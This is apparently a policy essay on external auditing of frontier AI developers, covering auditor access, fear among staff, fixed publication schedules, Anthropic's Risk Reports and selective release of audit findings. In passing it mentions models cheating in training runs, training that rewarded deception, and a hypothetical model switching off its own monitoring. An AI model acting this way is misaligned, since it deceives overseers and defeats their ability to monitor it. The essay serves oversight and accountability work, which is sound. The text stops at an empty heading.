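| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run, which OpenAI selected |
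| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Little public detail |

Some auditors have secured a depth of access that few outsiders have had. Apollo can question copies of a model from the middle of training and see which behaviour earned rewards. Transluce reports in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will be able to read models' raw written reasoning, examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and bring some of its own tests.

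OpenAI's four agreements are modest in breadth. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of a company's internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the company's models, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. OpenAI's agreements, as the company describes them, deal mainly with alignment and monitoring, so they leave largely unexamined what the agents could reach if the monitoring failed. None provides for an audit of how OpenAI divides its compute, so a new claim about its spending on safety would go unchecked.

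Transluce can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether to supply it. Disagreements go first to OpenAI's point of contact and can then go to its executives and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may also approach the committee directly. The right to appeal is valuable, but every stage is within the OpenAI group. A better safeguard is Transluce's plan to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined to supply, and how this affected its conclusions.

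UA.News reports that Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable. That is a sensible rule, but Apollo can't easily tell why OpenAI has withheld something. The rule would be much stronger if a vetted outsider could read the withheld item and decide whether the stated reason was true.

Finally, all the evidence comes from OpenAI. The assessors will work from its records, and Transluce will also use devices that it supplies. This is a minor worry for tests that the assessors run themselves, because they will see what the model does. For records of past events, they must trust that OpenAI's files are complete. The agreements therefore seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. They give the assessors far more private information than most earlier assessments had, but OpenAI set the limits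 on that access.

### Is this the access of an employee?

In September Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics quickly compared the agreements with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Those two are presumably Apollo and Transluce. UA.News reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Mother Jones reports that Transluce may speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who come in, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

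A developer can reasonably screen visitors, but choosing which employees the auditor interviews is harder to defend. Even a well-meaning manager who picks the three most knowledgeable engineers will probably pick people who built the system and believe in it. The manager is unlikely to pick someone who argued against the design, lost and moved to another team.

Von Arx also complained that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Like old requests for chips, these messages would be valuable to an auditor because people wrote them while doing the work, with no auditor in mind. If an engineer wrote in March that a monitor "misses half of these", and the safety case in June describes the monitor as reliable, the auditor can ask about the discrepancy.

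There are fair objections to letting the auditor read all internal chat. It contains legal advice, personal matters and customers' secrets, and staff who expect an outsider to read everything may have their frankest conversations elsewhere. A limited search would avoid most of these problems. The auditor could choose the channels, dates and search terms, and OpenAI's managers would not see the terms. A lawyer who works for neither side could remove privileged and private messages before the auditor reads the results.

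Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the company's terms, saying it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

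These are decent arguments that the agreements are a good start, but they don't show that OpenAI kept the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. GovAI's researchers describe employee-like access as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation, and the November terms give selected parts of each. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but concludes, seemingly correctly, that they fall short of Altman's commitment.

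The phrase "employee-like" is imprecise, because a junior engineer and a head of research see quite different things. METR proposed a better standard in October when it asked for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An auditor could check whether she has this access by asking an OpenAI researcher who investigates model misbehaviour to list the tools he uses in a normal week, and seeing which of them she lacks.

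### Staff who talk to auditors

An auditor with free access to employees still learns little if those employees are afraid to speak. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied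 leaking its intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three fired researchers wrote to the company's safety bodies, saying Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI rejects this account. In its statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would forgive good-faith mistakes. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

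Outsiders can't determine who is right. The accounts are partly compatible, since a person whose job is to talk to METR could still have told it something he shouldn't have. OpenAI must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and an auditor who encouraged leaks would not be welcome for long. But the remaining employees have to decide what to say to the next evaluator, and they know only that a colleague with that job lost it and says he doesn't know which conversation was the problem. The three wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Unclear rules are enough to cause that fear, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

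Limiting whom an auditor can interview, or leaving employees afraid to speak, could greatly reduce her chance of learning about a problem. Suppose ten employees know of a serious problem, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it in an interview. If the auditor interviews all ten, she has an 89 per cent chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the developer lets her speak to only three of them, the chance falls to 49 per cent. If fear reduces each employee's chance of mentioning it to 2 per cent, she has only an 18 per cent chance of hearing about it, even if she interviews all ten.

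A developer could reduce employees' fear of talking to the auditor by agreeing on a written rule with her and sending it to all staff. The rule would list the few things employees may not tell her, such as passwords, model weights and other people's personal data, and would permit everything else within the scope of the audit. If the company later suspected an employee of breaking the rule, a board committee or outside lawyer would have to approve any punishment, and the auditor could give evidence about what the employee had told her. Staff would also need a way to reach her that their managers can't monitor.

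Under the November terms, however, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor should look for independent confirmation anyway, since employees can be mistaken or hold grudges. But when the only evidence is what employees remember, the company decides whether the auditor can publish it.

### What access has to be turned into

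Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that evaluations produce useful results now that companies have promised access. Apollo Research has asked for more access than almost any other organisation, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

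Access produces evidence when the auditor uses it to run a test that the developer could have failed. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, gives three questions for judging such a test: what exactly the claim is, what the test measured, and why a result on that test supports the claim. Suppose a developer claims that nobody can talk its model into helping with a cyberattack, and an evaluator with excellent access tries 50 prompts from a public list without success. She has shown that the model resists 50 well-known prompts, but not that it would resist the new ones a serious attacker would write.

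The report should therefore state how much effort went into a test. OpenAI recommends that evaluators who test safeguards describe the version they tested, their strategy, their budget or effort, and the harness (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks). A poor harness can make a capable model look harmless. Two evaluators with identical access could also reach opposite conclusions in good faith if one had an afternoon and the other had a month.

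Even a thorough test may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. This is another reason to check test results against records of real work.

The auditor must also report what she couldn't see. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to be open about the nature of their access as well as their methods and findings. Financial auditors go further and qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if a client withholds records that could matter a great deal.

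An AI auditor can often estimate how much withheld records could change her findings. Suppose the developer with 200 training runs withholds 20 of them on security grounds. The auditor picks 50 of the other 180 at random and finds no cheating, so the rate among those 180 is probably below 6 per cent, or about 11 runs. But models could have cheated in all 20 withheld runs, which would bring the total to as many as 31 out of 200, or roughly 15 per cent. She should publish both percentages, and the developer can lower the second by showing her the missing runs.

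## What does a fixed publication schedule prevent?

A developer that can choose when an audit report comes out can do a lot to influence its effect, even if it can't change the text. Suppose an auditor concludes in early May that the company's monitoring is much weaker than it claims. The company plans to launch a model in late May and sell shares in June. If the contract says only that the report will appear after "a period of review", the company can keep asking for clarifications until July, after customers and investors have made their decisions. It could also publish the report promptly but on the evening before a public holiday, when fewer people are likely to notice it.

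A fixed schedule sets the publication date before the audit begins, so the developer can still delay the report but can't hide the delay. Without a date, outsiders can infer very little from the lack of a report, because the auditor may still be working. Suppose a date is set, one report in five is bad for the developer, the developer would delay three in five of the bad ones, and innocent causes such as illness would delay one in twenty of the good ones. If the date passes without a report, the chance that the findings are bad rises from 20 per cent to 75 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.16). A developer with good results therefore has a strong reason to publish on time.

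A fixed publication schedule adds deadlines to a promise to publish. Without them, a developer can publish three years later and still keep its promise. But unless the developer also commits to what its reports will contain, it can meet every deadline while leaving out the worst finding.

A fixed publication schedule does not control when the developer launches its model, so a developer that expects a bad report on 1 March can launch on 20 February. For a launch, the contract should therefore require the report to be published, say, ten working days before the model is released.

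### How governments release economic figures

Governments have published statistics on fixed dates for decades, because ministers have reason to want bad unemployment figures to come out after an election. In the United States, about three dozen series, including unemployment, inflation and GDP, are principal economic indicators. The White House budget office set the release rules in 1985, in Statistical Policy Directive No. 3. The statistical agencies announce the release dates before the year begins. The president may see the figures early, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, but the agency must keep anyone else's early access short and secure. The 1985 text barred officials outside the agency from commenting until an hour after the release, so that the public would hear the statisticians' account first.

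The pressure these rules guard against is well documented. In 1971 a career official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics described a small fall in unemployment more cautiously than the Labor Secretary had. The Nixon administration then ended the press briefings where the bureau's staff explained the monthly figures.

Britain has gone further in restricting early access. A 2008 order limited it to the 24 hours before publication, and in 2017 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped giving ministers and officials early access to its figures. One reason was an analysis by the economist Alexander Kurov for the Wall Street Journal, which found that shortly before British figures came out, the pound tended to move in the direction the figures warranted, as if someone were trading on them. Kurov and two co-authors later found that these early movements largely disappeared after the change.

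That is decent evidence that limits on access reduce leaks. It is much harder to show that the rules increase trust. In surveys, most British people who have a view of the ONS say they trust it, but most also did before 2017, and nobody has isolated the effect of the release rules.

Recent American experience shows fairly clearly that a fixed publication schedule can make delays obvious and get bad news out on time, but can't protect the person responsible for publishing it. Because of the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published September's employment report on 20 November instead of 3 October. Everyone who followed the figures knew how late it was and why. A few months earlier, on 1 August, the bureau had published a weak employment report on schedule, with large downward revisions to the previous two months. President Trump dismissed the head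 of the bureau within hours.

An AI auditor could adopt announced publication dates but not a ban on early access, because the developer needs to check a draft for factual errors and genuine secrets. The contract could instead limit early access to a few named employees for a fixed number of days, and forbid the developer to comment publicly until the report is out. Otherwise, its press office could brief journalists on the favourable findings the week before. If the developer's shares are publicly traded, early readers could also profit from what they know.

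### The last week of the quarter

The main weakness of fixed reporting dates is that people prepare for them. Benjamin Munyan measured this for banks in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market*, a 2015 working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Repos are short-term loans that banks take out against securities such as government bonds. Using confidential daily data, he found that non-American banks reduced their borrowing in one large American repo market by an average of $170 billion at the end of each quarter, about a tenth of the market. European banks accounted for most of the reduction.

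The likely explanation is how regulators measured debt. Many European banks reported their leverage, roughly the size of their balance sheet relative to their capital, as it stood on the last day of the quarter. American banks had to use averages of daily figures, so reducing their debt for one day lowered their reported leverage much less. The European banks reported on time, on fixed and public dates, but their reports still made them look safer than they were for most of the quarter.

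Chips are at least as easy to move as repo loans. Suppose a developer gives safety research 1.6 per cent of its compute for the first 12 weeks of a quarter and 20 per cent in the last week. A snapshot on the final day shows 20 per cent. The average for the quarter is:

(12 × 1.6 + 1 × 20) ÷ 13 ≈ 3 per cent

The developer could repeat this every quarter and publish four snapshots a year, each accurate when taken but showing nearly seven times the true share. A known date lets it prepare for exactly the right week, which it could not do for a random visit.

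As with an audit announced in advance, the remedy is to report the total for the period. The developer might still bring forward work planned for the next quarter, but that quarter's total would fall by the same amount.

Totals don't help with something that can change overnight, such as whether the monitoring is switched on. For such changes, the schedule needs reports triggered by events, with a deadline that runs from the event, so that a serious incident on 3 April isn't left for a report due in September.

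### Reports tied to launches

AI developers mostly publish safety information when they launch a model. A report tied to a launch covers the right model, but its authors must finish by the launch date or publish late. Anthropic said its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 would appear "shortly after the launch", which is too vague to show whether the report was late. The report came out in February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, when customers already had the model.

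The developer also decides what counts as a launch. If it uses a powerful model only internally, a schedule tied to public releases may never require a report.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, has required a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, lets each report describe the company as it stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic must also review noteworthy changes in its practices since the last report, which makes it harder to quietly drop an awkward subject.

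Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days from its own determination, so it also decides when the 30 days begin. A trigger that outsiders could verify, such as the day the hundredth employee gained access to the model, would leave less room for delay.

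Anthropic appears to have met its deadlines so far. The rule took effect on 24 February 2026, and the first Risk Report is also from February. The second came out on 14 August, about ten days before the six-month limit. It covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), so 14 August was also the last day the 30-day rule allowed.

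The deadline may have lowered the report's quality somewhat. Anthropic had asked its own model, Claude, to criticise part of the draft, and one of Claude's criticisms was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, The Next Web reports. It still published on schedule and included the criticisms. For readers, that is probably better than a more polished report in October.

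In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy then set (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had made the evaluations better, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The breach was trivial, and outsiders could judge that because the policy had stated an interval. But if a developer can double the interval after missing it, the schedule depends on the developer's continued goodwill. The policy still lets Anthropic change its own rules if its board approves and it publishes the changes.

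"Every three to six months" also lets Anthropic choose the exact date. After the August report, the next is due any day between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the form that companies submit to the SEC before offering shares to the American public, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If the offering falls within that period, a worrying Risk Report would do much more financial damage the week before it than the week after. Nothing suggests that Anthropic plans to exploit this. But the August report came out on Friday the 14th, in the middle of the holiday season, and nobody would have reason to wonder about the timing if the company had announced that date in the spring.

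Setting a publication date should be feasible, since Anthropic already sets deadlines for research projects, which are less predictable than reports. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match its outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October.

The policy has two triggers for a separate analysis, and neither is an incident. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but its February report had not considered these platforms. That report rated the risk from its models "very low", and the company now says the risk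 at that time was "low". Anthropic fixed the problem in April and described it four months later, in its August report. If an incident had also triggered an analysis, due within 30 days, readers could have learned in May that the February report was too optimistic.

The deadline for such a report should run from the day the company discovers the incident, because it may not notice one for months. A letter to Anthropic from U.S. Rep. Casar's office notes that the first of the company's 2026 hacking incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

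### When the outside review arrives

The timetable for outside review of the Risk Reports is looser. Anthropic requires a review only if a report covers a model that passes its threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The threshold is high. Either the model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must roughly double in speed, probably because of automation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. It had not done so when the August report appeared, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would at least request one next time.

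If there is a review, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their comments before it publishes the report or releases a model. It says it will try to work towards finishing reviews before the board sees the report.

Thirty days may be too short. METR began reviewing one section of the February report, on automated research, on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final text 52 days later, on 27 April (METR, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). It published the review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a considerably more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

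The delay also gave METR evidence that nobody had when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the model's risk was very low partly because the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. A review due before the launch might therefore have reached the opposite conclusion, or at least led METR to demand much more information.

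### How often should reports appear?

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists annual, half-yearly or quarterly cycles, ad hoc reviews and continuous auditing as options for internal audits. Frequent audits, whether internal or external, stay relevant but take more time from the people who build and test the models.

Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major AI model releases. Some models now replace each other faster than that. Anthropic introduced at least Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 between its first two Risk Reports. Opus 5 arrived after the August report's coverage date, so that report did not have to cover it. Mowshowitz remarks that a coverage date a month in the past would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while.

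The table shows how much time would pass between a new model's release and the first scheduled report that covers it, assuming that models come out at random times and that each report leaves out the last 30 days.

| Interval between reports | Average wait | Longest wait | New models per interval, one every 110 days | New models per interval, one every six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7 months | 13 months | 3.3 | 8.7 |
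| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 4 months | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If a new model replaces the old one every six weeks, even a quarterly report would cover only about one model in eight while it was still the latest. Monthly reports would leave almost no time for the work, since METR needed 52 days for one section. So no calendar interval suits claims about individual models when models change this quickly. Those claims need a report before each major release and another before wide internal use.

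Audit findings on other claims stay current for longer. Gomez and colleagues judge that the assurance from an audit decays fast for a model's behaviour, because new ways of tricking it keep appearing, more slowly for systems such as access controls and logs, and slowest for governance, such as who can stop a release. A yearly report on governance would therefore seldom be badly out of date. A compute total for a past quarter never goes out of date because the period is over, so quarterly totals published a fixed number of weeks after the quarter ends would work well however fast the models change.

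An auditor will sometimes not be ready by the deadline. Statistical agencies deal with this by publishing an early estimate on the announced day and revisions on later announced days, as the US government ordinarily does with its quarterly GDP figures. An auditor could likewise publish what she has established, list the open questions and name the day she will answer them. In August, Anthropic could have published its report on time and promised a fuller reply to Claude's two criticisms by a named day in September.

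## What changes when release is promised before the findings are known?

A developer with no duty to publish can commission an audit, read the findings and then decide whether to release them. This selective release can give readers a false picture even if every published report is accurate and every auditor honest, because the bad reports are missing and nobody outside knows how many there were. With a pre-committed release, the developer gives up that choice before it knows the findings.

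### What silence tells a reader

Suppose half of 100 developers commission an audit without telling anyone, 30 per cent of the audits go badly, and the developers publish only the good ones. Readers see 35 favourable reports. Of the 65 developers that publish nothing, 15 are hiding a bad audit and 50 never had one. The chance that a silent developer is hiding a bad audit is therefore 23 per cent (15 ÷ 65). Few customers would leave a developer over that chance, and most of the developers they left would have done nothing wrong.

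Now suppose the same 50 developers announce their audits beforehand and promise to publish the results. If one of them publishes nothing, it can't claim that it never had an audit. Some good reports may still go missing for innocent reasons, such as an auditor going out of business. If that happens to one good report in twenty, and all 15 developers with bad reports withhold them, a developer that publishes nothing will have a bad report about 90 per cent of the time (15 ÷ 16.75). Since hiding a bad report would achieve so little, most developers would probably publish it and add their own explanation.

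Selective release misleads people who judge the industry by its published reports, since all 35 are favourable although three audits in ten went badly. If each developer has only one audit, someone reading a single favourable report can still trust that the audit went well. When developers can have several audits each, individual reports become less reliable too.

### The best of three

Suppose an unsafe system passes any one audit 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because the auditor tries the wrong attacks. If the developer hires three auditors and may choose which report to publish, it has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one pass it can publish.

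How worrying this is depends on what share of systems are unsafe and how often safe ones pass. The table assumes that 30 per cent of systems are unsafe and that safe ones pass 90 per cent of the time.

| What the reader knows | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The developer had one audit and passed | 9% |
| The developer had three audits and published a pass | 17% |
| The developer had three audits, passed one and failed two | 86% |
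| The developer had three audits and passed them all | 0.5% |

A reader who sees one favourable report will normally assume there was only one audit and put the danger at 9 per cent, but if the developer has withheld two failed audits, the correct figure is 86 per cent.

These figures treat the audits as independent, which real audits aren't. An auditor is likely to miss an attack that the previous one overlooked, so two extra audits would still help an unsafe developer somewhat, but less than calculated here. A developer can also choose among results within a single audit. If the auditor uses ten measures, an unsafe system has a 20 per cent chance of passing each, and the developer can choose which one to publish, it will have at least one passing result to publish 89 per cent of the time.

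A promise to publish one named audit is too weak, because a developer could hire someone else for a secret rehearsal and announce the official audit only if the rehearsal went well. The promise should cover every outside audit of the same claim during, say, a year, including any that the developer cancels halfway. It should also name the measures in advance. The developer can still use a rehearsal to find and fix faults, which is good, but it has to list the rehearsal.

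### Why bad news should come out, and why it doesn't

There is an argument that none of this should be necessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper from the same year, reasoned that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so voluntarily, because buyers will assume the worst about those who don't.

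Suppose audits gave five developers safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and everyone knows that all five have a score. If none of them publishes, readers will assume the average, 50, for each. The developer with 90 does better by publishing. The average of the remaining four is then 40, so the developers with 70 and 50 publish as well. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this process unravelling.

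The unravelling argument depends on several conditions. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that fraud laws must be strong enough to confine sellers to truthful statements, and that disclosure must cost nothing. An independent auditor helps keep the statements truthful. But real industries often behave as if unravelling doesn't work. In 1998 the main trade association for American restaurants opposed a rule requiring Los Angeles County restaurants to display their hygiene grades. If the theory held, all but the dirtiest restaurants would already have wanted to display them.

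Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change their company's share price without harming its business. He answered that shareholders don't know whether a manager has any such information, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

A small model shows how much difference this makes. Let audit scores fall anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and let q be the chance that a developer has had an audit. Readers give every silent developer the average score of the silent group. A developer publishes if its own score is higher than that average, which we can call t. The silent group consists of developers without an audit, who average 50, and developers hiding a score below t, who average t/2. So:

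t = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − q) + q × (t/100)]

The solution is t = 100 × √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that a developer has had an audit | Developers hide scores below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even when readers are 99 per cent sure that an audit took place, developers with scores below 9 can hide their results, and the public most needs to know about those developers. Announcing the audit beforehand removes the doubt. Dye reached a similar result for companies in general in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*. The more likely investors are to know whether a company has received information, the less bad news it can get away with withholding.

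A promise to publish is worth demanding even though an announcement already does a lot. The model assumes that readers notice a missing report, draw the right conclusion and act on it. Customers who depend on a developer's product may do none of these things, and the developer can always say that the report is confidential or nearly ready. If the developer has promised to publish, withholding the report is a breach of contract, which is much harder to explain away.

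### The missing antidepressant trials

The best measurement of selective release comes from medicine, because American drug companies must register trials with the FDA if they intend to use them to get a drug approved. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) searched the medical journals for 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants.

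The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. In the published trials, 94 per cent looked positive, but the FDA judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

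Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the 22 unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them. The 11 trials whose reports were changed before publication are just as instructive for an AI audit. A promise to publish would have made the 22 public, but it would not have prevented the changes to the other 11 unless it also settled who controlled the text.

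Psychologists have tried something close to a pre-committed release. Before researchers collect the data for a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the results, whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

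Some of this gap must have other causes. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose to repeat the ones they doubt. But even among the registered reports of original research, only 50 per cent supported their hypothesis. Psychologists are unlikely to predict their results correctly 96 per cent of the time, so the promise to publish probably accounts for much of the difference.

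Neither study shows that funders suppress research on purpose. McCrabb and colleagues (2021) asked about this directly in their survey, *"He who pays the piper calls the tune"*. Of 104 researchers who had run trials on subjects such as smoking and diet, 18 per cent reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress findings from the trial. The most common complaint, from 9 per cent, was that a funder was reluctant to publish results it considered unfavourable. Only half of the researchers invited took part, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But the survey covered only researchers with published trials, so it missed anyone whose funder had suppressed an entire trial.

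Nobody can check AI audits for unpublished results as Turner did for antidepressant trials, because there is no public register of the audits that developers have commissioned. Selective release is still a real risk. When METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, it let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. As far as the public report shows, all four stayed to the end. If a fifth company had joined, disliked METR's findings and left, the report would have looked the same. METR acknowledges this and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

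### Two sets of contract terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) printed excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. A year later, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research summarised the terms of its embedded work at OpenAI. The two sets of terms differ on almost every point that matters for release.

| Question | OpenAI's external testers, 2025 | Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 |
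|---|---|---|
| Who approves the report? | OpenAI, in writing | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, and OpenAI may request redactions |
| What may OpenAI remove? | The excerpts set no limit, but OpenAI says it checks confidentiality and accuracy | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| When does secrecy end? | After two years for most information, never for trade secrets | Apollo's summary gives no date |
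| May the auditor discuss redactions? | The excerpts give no such right | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |
| May it say what it couldn't check? | The excerpts give no such right | Yes |

#### Who approves the text?

Under the 2025 terms, a tester needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. This requirement may be less restrictive in practice than its wording suggests. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften any language. But METR also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information.

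METR was right to add the warning, because an informal understanding about release fails in the only case where it is needed, when a finding would seriously hurt the company.

The companies have since moved some way, though not smoothly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic disputes that this description fits all its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently changed by 8 October.

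#### What may the developer remove?

The 2025 contracts define confidential information broadly enough to include the tester's own work product and anything she learned by using an unreleased OpenAI model. One excerpt exempts results from the public version of a model, but not results from earlier versions.

Suppose a tester finds in March that an unreleased model switches off its own monitoring. OpenAI corrects the fault and releases the model in May. The tester can now publish tests of the corrected model, but she still needs approval to tell anyone about the fault. If OpenAI uses the model only internally, she has no public version to test.

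Apollo's terms are much better, because OpenAI can't remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. But OpenAI can still remove confidential material, and the most damaging findings are often confidential, so it can have an acceptable reason for removing something it would like to remove anyway. Apollo's summary doesn't explain who decides if Apollo and OpenAI disagree about a removal. A vetted outsider with access to the full text could make that decision.

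OpenAI can also remove the evidence and leave the conclusion, as UA.News notes. Apollo might then report that training rewarded a model for deception but be unable to show an example. Readers would have to take Apollo's word for it, which is a loss, but a smaller one than if OpenAI could remove the conclusion.

#### How long does secrecy last?

A new model may replace the last one within months, so a report released after two years will mostly be of historical or legal interest. The two-year limit is still useful, because auditors who know their full findings will eventually be published have a reason to make sure those findings withstand scrutiny.

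A contract also needs a limit on how long the developer may take to review a draft, and the 2025 excerpts have none. Without a limit, a developer can keep a report unpublished by never replying, even though it has not refused permission. METR handled this well in its assessment of the four companies by sending them a draft a week before publication and telling them that this was a notice, not a request for approval. Where the developer has a right to redact, the contract could let the auditor publish if she hears nothing within 15 working days.

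#### May readers know about the redactions?

Readers can allow for missing material only if they know it is missing; otherwise they will take the report as complete. Disclosure of redactions varies a good deal, even for the same organisation. In its assessment of the four companies, METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, which it concedes was a subjective judgement. Several interesting supporting details were removed without a note. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions at all. They had been able to in some earlier evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

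Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess those conclusions. Marking every cut in the text with its length and the reason for it would be simpler and leave less to anyone's judgement. If a chapter on monitoring had nine pages of cuts, all labelled "trade secret", readers would know where to direct their questions.

#### May the auditor say what she couldn't check?

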